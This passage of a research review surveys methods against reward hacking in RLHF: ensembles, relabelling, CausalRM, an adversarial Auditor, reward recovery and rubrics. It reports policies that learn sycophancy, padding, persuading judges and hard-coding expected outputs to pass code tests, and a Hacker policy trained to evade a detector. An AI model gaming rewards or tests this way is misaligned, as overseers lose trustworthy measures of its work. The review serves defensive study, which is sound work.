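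Running five reward models also takes more memory and computation. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) aims to estimate a reward model's uncertainty without an ensemble. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes ensembles that use fewer resources, including one with several output layers on a shared language model. However, ensemble members that share most of their network are likely to make the same mistakes.

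### Why shared errors survive

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give a formula for how much averaging can help. If J reward models have errors with variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the error of their average score has variance

σ² × ( 1/J + ρ × (J − 1)/J )

If the errors of any two reward models have a correlation of 0.5, averaging five models leaves 60% of a single model's error variance, and averaging 100 leaves 50.5%. Adding more models can't bring it below 50%.

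Disagreement among the reward models in an ensemble cannot reveal an error they all share. If every model adds 1 point to padded answers, the scores are the same as they would be if padding really made answers 1 point better. Afrin and Shihab prove that nobody can distinguish these cases from the scores alone, so finding a shared error takes outside evidence, such as human ratings or a correctness check.

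Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, consider an ensemble of n reward models drawn independently from the same training process. As n grows, the ideal policy for the ensemble's average score approaches the ideal policy for the average reward over all models the process could produce, with a gap on the order of 1/√n. If that average reward is biased, the policy learns the bias however large the ensemble is.

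Later measurements also found modest gains. Afrin and Shihab used five judges to choose among 32 answers to each of 120 grade-school math problems. Choosing by the judges' average score gave a right answer for 10.0% of the problems, compared with 10.8% when using the lowest score or a disagreement penalty, and 7.5% when using the best single judge. Perfect selection would have reached 36.7%. No rule reliably beat the plain average, but five judges beat one by 2.8 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 5.8. The model that wrote the answers was very weak, with only 3% of its attempts correct, so the test is limited evidence about stronger policies.

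Large panels of language models have the same problem. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) used three language-inference tasks, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another, in which many people had labelled every item. The votes of 32 language models matched the spread of human answers about as well as 2 to 4 human labels would. Even an unlimited number of similar models would have matched it only about as well as 4 human labels.

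The choice of models in a panel matters more than their number. In panels of five or seven, replacing one or two members with individually weaker but less similar models raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points.

### New labels for new answers

A reward model learns least about the kinds of answers that were rare when people labelled its data. Suppose 0.1% of the starting policy's answers are longer than 600 words. Then 10,000 labelled pairs contain about 20 such answers. If training raises the share to 30%, 10,000 new pairs from the trained policy contain about 6,000, and people's labels on them can teach the reward model that the extra words do not help.

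In repeated collection, the current policy writes new answers, people compare them, engineers retrain the reward model, and the policy continues training against the new version. OpenAI did some of this for InstructGPT. Most of its comparisons covered answers from supervised models, but some covered answers from policies trained with PPO.

At the rates in Wu and colleagues' study of marked errors, a round of comparing four answers to each of 10,000 questions would take about 1,000 hours of work and cost about $16,500. Comparing long answers to expert questions would cost much more.

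In Razin and colleagues' 2025 experiments, training on the starting policy's own answers instead of other models' answers raised a reward model's on-policy accuracy by about 7 percentage points. But the labels came from another reward model and were collected only once.

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing an update in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*. They trained a policy to find answers that a reward model overrated, retrained the reward model on those answers, and used it to train a new policy. With Llama-3.1-8B, the rate of sycophancy was 43.1%, compared with 67.6% under the original reward model, but the helpfulness score also fell from 79.2 to 70.4. An automatic rule identified the overrated answers, so the experiment supports retraining reward models on new kinds of answers but does not measure the value of new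 human judgments.

New labels also contain any mistakes that labellers keep making. If hurried labellers accept well-argued wrong answers, another round of labelling will train the reward model to score those answers highly.

A small set of human ratings can be useful before training starts. Monteiro Paes and colleagues show how to predict the true reward of the ideal policy using only answers from the starting policy. Each answer's true rating gets a weight of exp(r / β), where r is the reward model's score. Suppose the policy writes three answers equally often:

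| Answer | Human rating | Reward model's score |
|---|---|---|
| Poor | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Good | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Overrated | 0.2 | 1.2 |

The average human rating is 0.40 before training. The formula predicts that it will be 0.49 after training with β at 0.5, but 0.30 with β at 0.1. Developers would learn that this reward model is useful only with a strong KL penalty. A good estimate could take close to 1,000 answers per prompt, far too many for people to rate. Real policies also differ from the ideal one. In experiments, PPO and GRPO gained much less reward than the theory allows for the same KL divergence.

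### Separating quality from superficial features

ODIN, an earlier method, stops a reward model from favouring length by giving it separate outputs for quality and length, and training the policy only on the quality output. Engineers who use this method have to know in advance which feature to separate from quality.

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, tried to avoid naming the features. An ordinary reward model represents an answer as a list of numbers and calculates the score from that list. Their method, CausalRM, divides the information between two smaller lists and uses only one of them for the score. Training has four aims:

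- The scoring list should predict people's choices.
- It should carry as little other information as possible.
- The other list should be useless for predicting those choices, even to a second network trained to try.
- The two lists together should be enough to reconstruct the original one, so that details such as length have somewhere to go.

To test the method, the researchers added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the preferred answers and 20% of the rejected ones in the training data. In the test data, the phrase was equally common in both. An ordinary reward model trained on the altered data was 11.4 percentage points less accurate than one trained on unaltered data, while the difference for CausalRM was 1.7 points. The average score CausalRM gave to math solutions also hardly changed with their length.

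Policies trained with CausalRM also performed better. After PPO, the math policy solved 74.0% of the problems in the main tests, compared with 67.8% for one trained with an ordinary reward model. In dialogue, the language model Qwen3-Max rated the CausalRM policy's answer better in 54.8% of comparisons and the other policy's better in 12.1%, and the rest were ties.

Preference data can't fully support the name "causal." In the test, the added phrase predicted the training labels, so none of the four aims required CausalRM to keep it out of the scoring list. Similarly, if people always choose the longer answer, their choices can't show whether they value the length or something that comes with it.

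A reward model that resists one superficial feature can still be unsafe to train against. InfoRM, an earlier method that also limits the information used to compute the score, lost only 4.0 points in the phrase test. But a math policy trained with it solved 48.0% of the problems, down from 66.9% before reinforcement learning.

### Training against exploits

Beigi and colleagues' main method leaves the reward model unchanged and adds a detector, which they call the Auditor. They retrained the reward model on known exploits only as a comparison.

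A second policy, the Hacker, learns to write answers that score highly and escape detection. The Auditor reads the reward model's internal numbers and learns to distinguish the Hacker's exploits from answers that people preferred. To pick out likely exploits, the researchers look for answers that score higher than the preferred answer but differ from the rejected one in an unusual direction inside the reward model. The Hacker and the Auditor take turns improving, and the finished Auditor then adjusts the reward for ordinary training:

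adjusted reward = score × (probability that the answer is genuine)^γ

Among answers with similarly high scores, the Auditor gave genuine answers an average probability of 0.89 and exploits an average of 0.21. With γ at 2, the rule multiplies the score by the square of this probability, so a score of 2.0 becomes 1.58 at 0.89 and 0.09 at 0.21. The rule requires positive scores, because multiplying −2.0 by a small fraction would raise it toward zero.

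The results for Llama-3.1-8B include an ordinary ensemble and the retrained reward model:

| Method | Sycophancy | Helpfulness | Answer length in tokens | Gaming of code tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 44.8 | 142 | 3.8% |
| PPO, one reward model | 67.6% | 79.2 | 341 | 56.9% |
| PPO, ensemble | 49.8% | 66.9 | 219 | 40.6% |
| PPO, retrained reward model | 43.1% | 70.4 | 184 | 32.3% |
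| PPO, Auditor | 36.4% | 78.6 | 157 | 18.4% |

The Auditor reduced all three exploits the most and kept nearly all the gain in helpfulness. The pattern was the same with two other language models. In the coding tasks, though, gaming was still almost five times as common as before training.

The defence is also weaker against unfamiliar exploits. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1, Auditors trained on either sycophancy or length scored between 0.75 and 0.77 when tested on the other. Transfer scores fell to between 0.55 and 0.62 when either the training or the test involved code. Beigi and colleagues note that the method may miss failures caused by faults in the preference data, because the Auditor's examples of good answers come from that data.

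### Recovering what the policy learned

A developer may have the trained policy and its starting version but not the reward model. In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) infer a reward from the difference between the two policies. They train a new network to recognize the trained policy's answer among several from the starting policy. If the trained policy exactly solves the RLHF objective, this recovers the reward in that objective up to a constant for each prompt and a change of scale. DPO's implicit reward uses the same relation between policy and reward, but here the reward is a separate network that researchers can inspect.

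A second tool, a sparse autoencoder, breaks the network's final internal numbers into many features, of which only a few are active for any one answer. The score is approximately the sum of the features' contributions. Suppose correctness adds 1.1 points, clarity adds 0.4 and restating the question adds 0.5, for a total of 2.0. If restating the question is an exploit, developers can remove its contribution and train on 1.5, or subtract it again as a penalty and train on 1.0.

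The researchers found such features by using labelled examples of a known exploit and looking for features that contributed much more to the score than usual. They found 22 for excessive length, including features for restatement, needless caveats and padding.

In tests with five known reward models, the recovered scores had rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.89 with the original scores. The flagged features also identified answers that exploit the reward model better than the proxy reward did, scoring 0.86 to 0.91 on the same 0.5-to-1 detection scale, compared with 0.68 to 0.72.

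Further training with a penalty on those features cut refusals of harmless requests from 23.4% to 8.2%, while appropriate refusals of harmful requests rose slightly, from 89.8% to 91.2%. In a separate test of overoptimization, the gap between the proxy and true rewards fell from 1.86 to 0.41.

This method works only after the policy has learned the exploit, and it needs roughly 100 to 500 examples of the exploit. It is therefore better suited to fixing a known problem than to finding an unexpected one.

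### Written reasons, rubrics and automatic checks

A judge's written reasons can show what is wrong with an answer, which a score such as 0.4 does not. In R-Align, checking these reasons exposed a flawed judge, and the policy trained with that judge later collapsed.

In 2025 experiments with Text2Grad by Wang, Wang and colleagues, training on written critiques beat training with an ordinary reward model by 3.6 percentage points on programming problems, but only when GPT-4o had reasoned before marking the training data. The critiques also showed where the errors were, so the written reasons may not explain the whole gain.

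Judges that write reasons can make a new kind of mistake, which is to give a plausible explanation that isn't the real basis for the verdict. A policy can also learn to write whatever persuades the judge.

A rubric tells the judge what to look for. For the question about cleaning a bathroom with bleach, it might be:

| Requirement | Points |
|---|---|
| Warns against mixing bleach with ammonia | 4 |
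| Gives correct instructions | 3 |
| Recommends opening a window | 2 |
| Is easy to follow | 1 |

Under the rubric, an answer that lacks only the warning gets 6 out of 10, however good or bad the other answers are. Comparisons do not provide such a fixed standard. In an example from Monteiro Paes and colleagues, an answer that begins with a refusal and then provides harmful instructions might beat one that provides them immediately. Both answers are unsafe, and a rubric could give both 0.

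But a rubric can leave out something important. An answer could earn the 4 points for its warning and then recommend a second cleaning product that contains ammonia, unless the judge counted that as an incorrect instruction. Training on the rubric can push the policy to do only the minimum that satisfies each line, and the language model that applies the rubric can misread the answer. Olmo 3's judge for general chat, which grades answers by written instructions, has similar risks.

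Automatic checks remove the need for a learned reward model where software can test the result. They can also supplement one, as in Cheng and colleagues' math experiments, where a small share of answer checks kept training stable.

The new weakness is that tests can be incomplete. In Beigi and colleagues' coding tasks, the policy could see the tests and either solve the problem or game the tests, for example by writing the expected outputs directly into the program. Training with ordinary PPO made gaming far more common but raised success on hidden tests only from 31.6% to 37.1%. Hidden tests make this kind of cheating harder, but they cover only the cases someone thought to include.

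### Who judged the results

Most of these remedies have evidence from other models or automatic tests, and much less from people:

| Remedy | Main judge of the results |
|---|---|
| Ensembles, Coste and colleagues | A reward model with 7 billion parameters |
| Ensembles, Eisenstein and colleagues | A larger reward model and the language model PaLM 2 |
| Ensembles, Afrin and Shihab | Known answers to math problems |
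| CausalRM | Qwen3-Max for dialogue, known answers for math |
| Auditor | GPT-4o, GPT-4 and task-specific measures |
| Recovered objective | Known reward models and GPT-4 |
| Written critiques, Text2Grad | Programming tests and overlap with human-written summaries |

Li, Yu and Li compared their panels with human labels but did not use the panels to train a policy. In two of the studies on marking parts of an answer, people compared trained policies. They slightly preferred Wu and colleagues' policy, but that could easily be chance. CH-Wang and colleagues' policy had a clearer advantage.

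Model judges can share the errors they are supposed to detect. In Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments, the larger reward model had learned from the same preference data as the ensembles, and its judgments revealed less reward hacking than those of PaLM 2, which had not learned from that data. Human judgments can also be unreliable. In Wen and colleagues' study, people with only a few minutes per answer accepted more wrong answers after the model was trained with RLHF. A convincing human test would therefore also need to give people enough time and a way to check the facts.
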